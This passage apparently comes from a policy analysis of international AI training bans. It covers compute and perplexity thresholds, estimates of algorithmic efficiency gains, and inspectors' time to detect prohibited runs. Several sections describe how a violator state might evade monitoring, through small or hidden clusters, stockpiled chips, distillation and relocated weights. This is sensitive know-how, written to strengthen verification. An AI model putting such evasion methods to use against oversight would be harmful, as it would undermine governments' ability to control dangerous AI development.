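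Earlier proposals also varied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge that would confine training above 10^23 FLOP to a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues used the terms "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of numbers. These terms are closer to what governments care about, but inspectors would have to argue over whether a particular run was illegal.

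Scher and colleagues call MIRI's figures best guesses. They had the ban start at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained with less to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they wanted some margin for better algorithms. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they considered a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall published weights, but the lower limit is meant to stop people from modifying them on a large scale.

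Monitoring begins at training runs of 10^22 FLOP, which take 16 H100s about a week using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, or 18 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak. Models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists would not use that much by accident. By monitoring larger runs, inspectors would also learn how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute.

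Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Even on the faster assumptions, the chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's team chose not to set the number lower, partly because small clusters are hard to find. They judged that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They were unsure about 1,000, and thought that finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

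A 100-day run at MIRI's limit needs about 290 H100s, and MIRI's own authors doubt that inspectors could find a cluster that small. A 10^27 FLOP run of the same length needs a thousand times as many chips, which would be hard to hide, but a limit that high may permit dangerous models. Treaty drafters could separately state how much training they consider dangerous and the smallest amount inspectors can realistically detect, as the IAEA did for large reprocessing plants, so that governments can see the gap.

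### Thresholds in existing law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second with network links above 100 gigabits a second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

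Crossing one of these thresholds gives a developer duties but does not prohibit the training. A developer in Europe may train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it meets its obligations, and a regulator that learns of the run a month late can still demand the evaluation. The thresholds are therefore poor evidence of where danger begins. They also reflect how many developers a regulator can supervise and how much paperwork it is fair to impose. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI, and Ansari cites advice to the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. Ansari also notes that regulators cannot independently check the totals developers report. That may be tolerable for a disclosure rule, but a ban would need independent checks.

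### Why physics does not supply the number

Cochran and the IAEA disagreed over the significant quantity, but physics limits how far a clever designer can reduce the mass of plutonium a bomb needs. Below a certain mass, which depends on its density and surroundings, plutonium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

No known physical law sets a useful minimum for the compute that a dangerous model needs. Researchers know only how much compute past models used with the methods available at the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, by itself cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. They warn that an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer operations. The right threshold therefore falls over time and could fall suddenly.

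A model can also gain capability through post-training that isn't included in the count of its training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with about 2 × 10^25. Post-training can take too little compute to reach MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, it reaches that limit only for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

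Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model's compute total leaves out what went into the stronger model. Ansari lists distillation as a way around a threshold, along with fine-tuning and splitting a training run across several places that report separately.

Finally, some capability comes from inference. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more computing time. An actor with a permitted model and enough chips to run it for longer may therefore get results that would otherwise require a larger training run. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that dangerous AI may not always depend on very large training runs, which is one of their reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

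### Compute as a first filter

Some researchers conclude that regulators rely too much on compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. If so, a fixed compute threshold will catch some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. Hooker headed a research lab at Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends changing thresholds over time, using other tests alongside them, and defining more clearly how to count FLOP.

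Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average prediction error), models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. These correlations are inexact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds. A regulator needs a cheap test that can identify, before training starts, the few models worth examining. Compute works for this because a developer who uses less of it, with the same algorithms, gets a weaker model. The regulator can then closely examine the models this test identifies before deciding what their developers must do. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment.

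This is a good defence of the European and American thresholds, but it supports only part of a training ban. Heim and Koessler think regulators should attach only light requirements to a crude measure, such as a report or an evaluation. MIRI's draft requires much more from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve a run in writing before it starts, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The Miotti and Aguirre proposals require a licence from 10^25 FLOP. These burdens are heavier than Heim and Koessler had in mind, but compute still works as a filter, because someone examines each run before deciding whether to allow it. A ban at 10^24 FLOP doesn't use compute as a filter, because no closer examination follows except for exempted uses such as medicine. The case for the ban depends on the claim that examining a finished model would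 be too late. Evaluators can also correct a filter's error when a harmless model crosses the threshold, but not when a dangerous one stays below it, because they never see that model.

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. Scher and colleagues are less confident, because a single invention can match years of ordinary progress and may come with little warning. A few months with an outdated threshold may do little harm under a disclosure rule, but under a ban, someone could train a prohibited model in that time.

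### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting AI development by perplexity instead of compute (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before any post-training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values mean better prediction. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47%.

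On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

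Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit partly accounts for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a limit set at 0.70 would still apply. For this reason, a commenter from METR, an AI evaluation group, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

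Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more sceptical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

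In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used reasoning models with published weights to estimate how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among models with the same perplexity before post-training, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if post-training and longer inference were the only ways left to improve.

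Loss per token is also difficult to compare between companies. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each company also tests on its own private code, so inspectors would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

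With such a test set, inspectors at a declared site could follow the loss during a run and stop the run when the loss reached the agreed level. But they could not measure the loss of a model they had not found, and satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal it. To search for hidden runs, they would still have to convert the loss limit into a number of chips and months, and repeat the calculation whenever algorithms improved.

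## Estimating how fast that amount falls

Anyone who sets a training limit has to know how quickly it will go out of date. Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes C0 operations today, and better methods divide this amount by g each year. After t years, the same capability takes C0/g^t operations. The amount halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which is 7.6 months if g is 3 and 3.6 months if g is 10.

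MIRI chose its limit of 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. Ruling out the same capabilities at the end of 2026, a year and a half later, would require a limit of about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP if g is 3, or about 2 × 10^21 if g is 60. The second figure is below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring.

Both values of g come from published research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, citing a study from 2024. Researchers get these figures by fitting equations to models' prediction errors, combining benchmark scores, or looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute.

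### Prediction errors of older models

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

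Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other symbols on the right are constants. To represent progress, the team replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A 2020 model then behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more data. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

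The team compared about 90 versions of this equation and chose one that did well at predicting results for models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 5.3), which later papers round to 3.

This estimate is best read as a description of past progress. It covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), lead author Anson Ho conceded that this assumption could bias the result badly. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also reports a much wider confidence interval,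 1.5 to 64, after an update to the data.

### Benchmark scores joined together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability with benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because prediction error on old text is a poor guide to what current models can do. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, linking the benchmarks through models tested on several of them. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

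They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

In this equation, k is the capability gained from extra compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

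The estimate of k is the weak point because the team based it on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 (no progress) to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all the models with known compute, they got a factor of about 3, but that method tends to attribute gains from better algorithms to compute.

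### Later models that match earlier ones

A more direct method is to pick a capability and record, month by month, the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Scher (2025) did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher measured capability by a model's score on an index of ten benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each of twelve score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. At nine of the twelve levels, the compute required fell more than tenfold a year. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgment was 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

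The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. If that pace continued for a full year, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40. The newer model reasons at length before answering, so extra compute at inference makes up for some of its smaller training run. That explains only part of the fall, because Scher found that the two models were very close in capability before post-training.

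Other direct comparisons give slower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and is far better at answering exam questions. From this, Ho derives that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. In image recognition, an older study cited by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

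Each of Scher's trend lines goes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can distort it. At one score level, the compute required appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, which had an enormous training run, was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, by Epoch AI's estimate, much less compute. Anthropic's methods were presumably already more efficient than xAI's, and the drop didn't come from better algorithms invented in that week.

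A critic who commented on Scher's post thought such cases were driving the result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. Their forecasts were fairly close, however. Scher predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model would take 20 times less compute within a year, and the critic predicted about 13 times less.

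### Whether small runs benefit

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the previous standard design) to transformers, cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to less than 100. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

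The gap narrows if savings grow with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Savings grow when the loss falls faster with compute under the new method than under the old. If the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^−p for the old method and C^−q for the new one, the saving is proportional to C^(1 − p/q). It is constant if p and q are equal, and grows with compute if q is larger.

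Extrapolating the measurements to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a total compute reduction of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and amount of data. As Ho points out, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on a trend holding over another five orders of magnitude.

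Better algorithms save less compute in smaller training runs, which would matter for someone training on a laptop but not for the hidden clusters that inspectors would be looking for. The runs that benefit least in this study used 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 performs in less than half a minute. Sixteen H100s, the smallest cluster MIRI would monitor, can do 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the full saving.

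The study gives a good reason to doubt forecasts that measure progress against old models. Developers can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A violator in 2027 will start from the methods of 2027, so the rate that matters is how fast developers improve on those methods.

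That objection applies less to Scher's estimates, because Scher compared models released since 2023, nearly all of them transformers. Something other than the switch from LSTMs must have reduced the computing power needed to train them. One candidate is better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer datasets. On a simple reading of its result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data. Some of the improved datasets are public, so a violator can download them without employing the people who made them.

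### Choosing a rate

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured pre-training up to 2023. Scher measured how fast other developers match a capability once someone has reached it, so that estimate includes gains from post-training and from copying stronger models. Several estimates are around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading, since some of them concern the cost of training and another concerns the cost of running a finished model.

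The catch-up rate is usually the right one for an inspector, who needs to know how small a cluster could now produce a capability that governments already consider dangerous. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls this a rough guess that might change from day to day, but it is still a better central figure than 3, which leaves out post-training. A planner could use 10 as the main case and test whether the plan would still work at 60.

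### Chips, power and money

For example, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 after ln 10 / ln g years if its length stayed the same. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a similar calculation with a factor of 3 and conclude that monitoring must either widen over time or start out wide.

The power needed falls faster than the number of H100-equivalents because chips also become more energy-efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), leading chips' computing per watt has doubled about every two years. If each H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, then 100,000 of them draw 130 megawatts. The power needed then falls by a factor of 1.4g a year.

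| Factor g a year | Time to fall to 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents after one year | Power after one year | Power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 33,000 | 31 MW | 7.4 MW |
| 10 | 1 year | 10,000 | 9.3 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 60 | 6.7 months | 1,700 | 1.5 MW | 0.02 MW |

Satellites become unreliable for finding data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts. Even at the slowest of these rates, a run that now needs one of the world's larger data centres would draw less than that after two years. At a factor of 10 a year, it would fall below that level in about a year. At a factor of 60 a year, the run would need 28 H100-equivalents after two years, and the 18 kilowatts it would draw would be hard to notice in an ordinary office building.

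The power figures assume that the violator can buy the latest chips. A country under export controls, or one using chips it hid before the agreement, may have only H100s. After two years at a factor of 3, its cluster would draw about 14 megawatts instead of 7.4. At that rate, controls on new chips would delay the fall in power by only about eight months, and by less if algorithms improve faster.

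The money needed also falls. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the computing power each dollar buys rose about 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the 290 H100s needed to reach MIRI's limit in 100 days would have cost about $9 million. If both trends continued and g were only 3, chips able to train an equally capable model in the same time would cost about $450,000 two years later.

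### What could change the rate

Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, so distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a capability but does not let a developer go beyond the best existing model.

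A training ban would affect these two cases differently. A violator trying to match existing models could learn from the many whose weights are public, so the compute needed could keep falling quickly. The rates in the table may be too fast for a violator trying to build something more capable than any existing model, because there would be no stronger model to copy. No one knows C0, the compute such a model would take today, so inspectors would have to guess both that amount and how fast it falls.

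A limit on compute might also slow the search for better algorithms. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look unremarkable in a small experiment and show its benefit only in a large one. Researchers limited to small experiments might miss such methods, even if efficiency research itself were not restricted.

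A ban would probably slow progress in algorithms, but it could also speed it up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a shortage of compute pushes developers to look for savings, and cites techniques from DeepSeek as examples of what such labs can produce. Developers can also improve their data without inventing a new design. It would therefore be risky to set a deadline that assumes a slowdown before anyone has measured it.

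AI systems that do AI research could make the required computing power fall faster. Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which developers may be able to automate relatively early. The improved systems could then help find further improvements.

Researchers who model this feedback use a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI researchers could make themselves more productive at an accelerating pace without more chips. If it is below 1, each round of improvement contributes less and the process fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues that some are biased downward because they assume efficiency has grown only threefold a year, and that nearly all are biased upward because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training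 runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not halt it.

On balance, Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year if AI research is automated. After a gain that large, the run in the table would fit on a single H100.

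Inspectors might get some warning of a faster trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues created artificial benchmark data in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also gave a false alarm in 38% of the trials with no acceleration, so an alarm would justify an investigation but not an immediate change to the limit. If g had risen to 60 and detection took three months, the compute needed for a dangerous model would have fallen by almost two-thirds before the alarm.

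## Working out how much time there is to detect a training run

Once inspectors have an estimate of the compute a dangerous model needs, they can work out how long a violator would take to train one. If the run needs C operations and the violator has N chips, each doing s useful operations a second, the run takes

T = C / (N × s)

seconds. This is the AI counterpart of the nuclear conversion time. As an illustration, the table gives T for three sizes of run on four sizes of cluster, with s at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s (an H100 at 40% of its peak).

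| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

Real runs could be faster or slower than these estimates. Training in an 8-bit format might halve the times, but a developer cannot always use 100,000 chips on a small run. Each training step has to finish before the next begins, and beyond some number of chips, a step has too little work to keep them all busy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for inspecting AI chips, assumes that developers can divide a run perfectly among any number of chips. This probably overestimates how fast violators can train, but that is the safer error when setting a deadline for detection.

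The formula also means that a run of a given size takes a fixed number of chip-days, however many chips the violator uses. A 10^24 FLOP run takes about 29,000 H100-days, which could be 1,000 chips for 29 days or 29,000 chips for one day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this fixed total to check declared sites. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did, inspectors would verify the register, and the operator would then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

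A lower limit requires a more accurate register. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 36.5 million H100-days of computing available a year. A 10^26 FLOP run would use 8% of them, and a 10^24 FLOP run 0.08%. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the site's work could rule out the larger run but not the smaller one.

### Lower limits and shorter deadlines

Suppose governments lower a limit on training compute from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP because better algorithms have made smaller runs dangerous. A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then train a prohibited model in 7 hours instead of 29 days. The largest data centre known in mid-2026 could do it in an hour. Governments need the lower limit to keep violators from gaining the dangerous capability, but inspectors at large sites would have almost no time to detect a run that breaks it.

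If inspectors visit such a site every 30 days and the run starts on a random day, they have a 96% chance of arriving during a 29-day run but only a 1% chance of arriving during a 7-hour run. Daily visits would raise the chance for the 7-hour run to only 29%, and most visits that did fall during the run would come too late to stop it. To meet a deadline of hours, inspectors have to stay at the site permanently or install instruments that report continuously.

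International inspectors already rely heavily on such instruments. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that international inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. Its examples include the IAEA's always-on cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities of the international nuclear test monitoring network.

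Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the information supporting AI verification must also flow more or less continuously for other governments to believe it. They expect inspectors to work intensively during the first check of a data centre's hardware, then return only when the operator changes equipment, for random checks, or when another government demands a visit. They acknowledge that each continuous flow of data out of a site gives spies another way in.

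A violator could use only part of a large site. A 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips takes 29 days. That gives inspectors far more time, but an instrument measuring the whole site's electricity use would have to detect a change of about 1%. This tactic works less well against inspectors who examine randomly chosen chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves a violator's chance of escaping by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds in which to pick one of the chips involved.

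### From obtaining chips to using the model

The run times above assume that the chips are already installed and the developer knows how to train the model, much as nuclear conversion times assume that only the material is missing. A less prepared violator has to obtain chips, build or adapt a site, run experiments, train the model, post-train it and put it to use. These steps are the AI version of an acquisition path, and inspectors could notice a violation at any point along it.

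How long it takes to obtain chips depends almost entirely on what chips and chip supply chain already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers having governments take both out of service, in which case a country that wanted to break the agreement might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. MIRI's team did not propose this, because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They admit that leaving the chips in place could make a violation too quick for other governments to stop.

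At the other extreme, this step takes no time for a government that already has hidden chips when the agreement begins. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them. If a violator still has to buy chips, the purchase is inspectors' earliest chance to detect it, because so few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They also expect developers to get better at distributed training, which would let several small sites do the work of a large one.

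A site for 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 130 megawatts, so the violator has to arrange a large power supply and probably build something. Both take time and are visible to outsiders. There is little published evidence on how long this would take in secret. A site for 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1.3 megawatts, which many existing industrial buildings could supply.

Experiments are much harder to notice. Under MIRI's draft treaty, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and 1,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in 7 hours. A violator could test a training method at this scale in a monitored data centre without explaining it to anyone. The researchers may be easier to notice than the computing. MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and Barnett thinks a government would find it hard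 to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. AI systems that could do the research themselves would remove this source of warning.

1,000 H100s can finish 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the most MIRI's draft would allow, in three days. Reinforcement learning at the scale the largest developers use may take much longer. Running the finished model takes so few chips that inspectors would have little to look for.

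The best early warning therefore comes from chips and buildings, and better algorithms reduce the need for both. Suppose a violator wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. That would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents and 38 megawatts. If the violator spends 18 months acquiring the chips and preparing a site, inspectors have about 21 months between the first purchase and the finished model.

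After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the same run needs 290 H100-equivalents and less than 0.4 megawatts. A violator may already have that many chips and a building that can power them. The run would still take 100 days, but it would no longer need 18 months of preparation. The gain would take four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and two years if it fell tenfold a year.

The violator could instead keep all 29,000 chips and finish the run in a day. Someone hiding a cluster will usually prefer to use fewer chips, but someone misusing a declared data centre already has the chips and benefits more from finishing before inspectors can react. As training needs less computing power, inspectors will probably have less time to detect a run at declared sites and more difficulty finding undeclared ones.

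*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic picture of how visible training will be. It projects that by 2030, if trends continue, the largest training runs will use 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A run of that size would be hard to hide, but a violator would need one only to build the most capable model in the world. Inspectors enforcing a ban also have to catch anyone reproducing an older capability with far fewer chips.

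### Why the deadline is the end of training

The same paper compares training to enriching uranium in centrifuges, because inspectors can monitor both while they are happening. The comparison no longer holds once the work is finished. A kilogram of enriched uranium is in only one place at a time. If inspectors find it, they can measure it, seal it or have it shipped abroad, and the violator has a kilogram less. Governments can lose track of uranium, as they have in Iran, but they would regain most of what they lost if they found it again.

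Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Barnett puts the leading open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, because they run the model on different groups of chips and regularly save checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model). Tamper-proof logs would not solve the problem, because the developer might still be able to extract the weights from the hardware, and would find this much easier than an outside thief would. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a government that had destroyed every copy would struggle to prove it.

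Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Shavit expects that people could run such models on consumer graphics cards, and thinks that enforcing rules on those cards would require unacceptable surveillance of private computers. Inspectors who detect a run after it ends can still start monitoring the developer's other computing, which Barnett considers the minimum response. But someone may already have taken a copy of the model elsewhere.

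Inspectors would be unwise to count on post-training for extra time, even though it usually comes after the main run. The violator can move the weights to a smaller cluster at another location and do the post-training there, so the end of the main run may be the last point at which inspectors know where the weights are.

Stopping a run before it ends may only delay the model if the violator has kept a recent checkpoint. Suppose the authorities cut the power 200 days into a 289-day run on 10,000 H100-equivalents. With a checkpoint from just before the shutdown, a second cluster of the same size could finish the model in about 89 days, and a cluster of 100,000 could do it in about 9. To prevent this, the authorities have to secure the checkpoints or deny the violator other chips. If they can do neither, stopping the run on day 20 is much better than stopping it on day 200, although both are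 before the deadline.

### When an alarm comes early enough

A timeliness goal is useful only if

D + R < L

where D is the delay between some step in the acquisition path and the alarm, R is the response time, and L is the time from that step to the finished model. In the earlier example of a 100-day run and a 30-day response, this leaves 70 days for the alarm. If the run takes 29 days, no alarm during the run is early enough, and inspectors have to notice the preparations.

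The delay before an alarm varies, so a goal also needs a probability. Suppose signs of a violation turn up at random, at a steady average rate, and the average delay is μ. The chance of an alarm in time is then

1 − e^(−(L − R)/μ)

For this to be at least 90%, the average delay μ can be at most (L − R)/2.3, which is about 30 days for the 100-day run.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar condition to an agreement in which two countries pause the development of more capable AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supposes that the country that is behind secretly resumes development and the other responds by restarting its own programme. The deadline is when the violator would catch up, not when a particular training run ends, so the other country must detect the violation and restart in less time than the violator needs to catch up.

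In Gan's main example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day. It needs longer than six months because part of its earlier progress came from learning what the leader was doing, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waited two. Neither country trains a more capable model during the wait, but both keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months.

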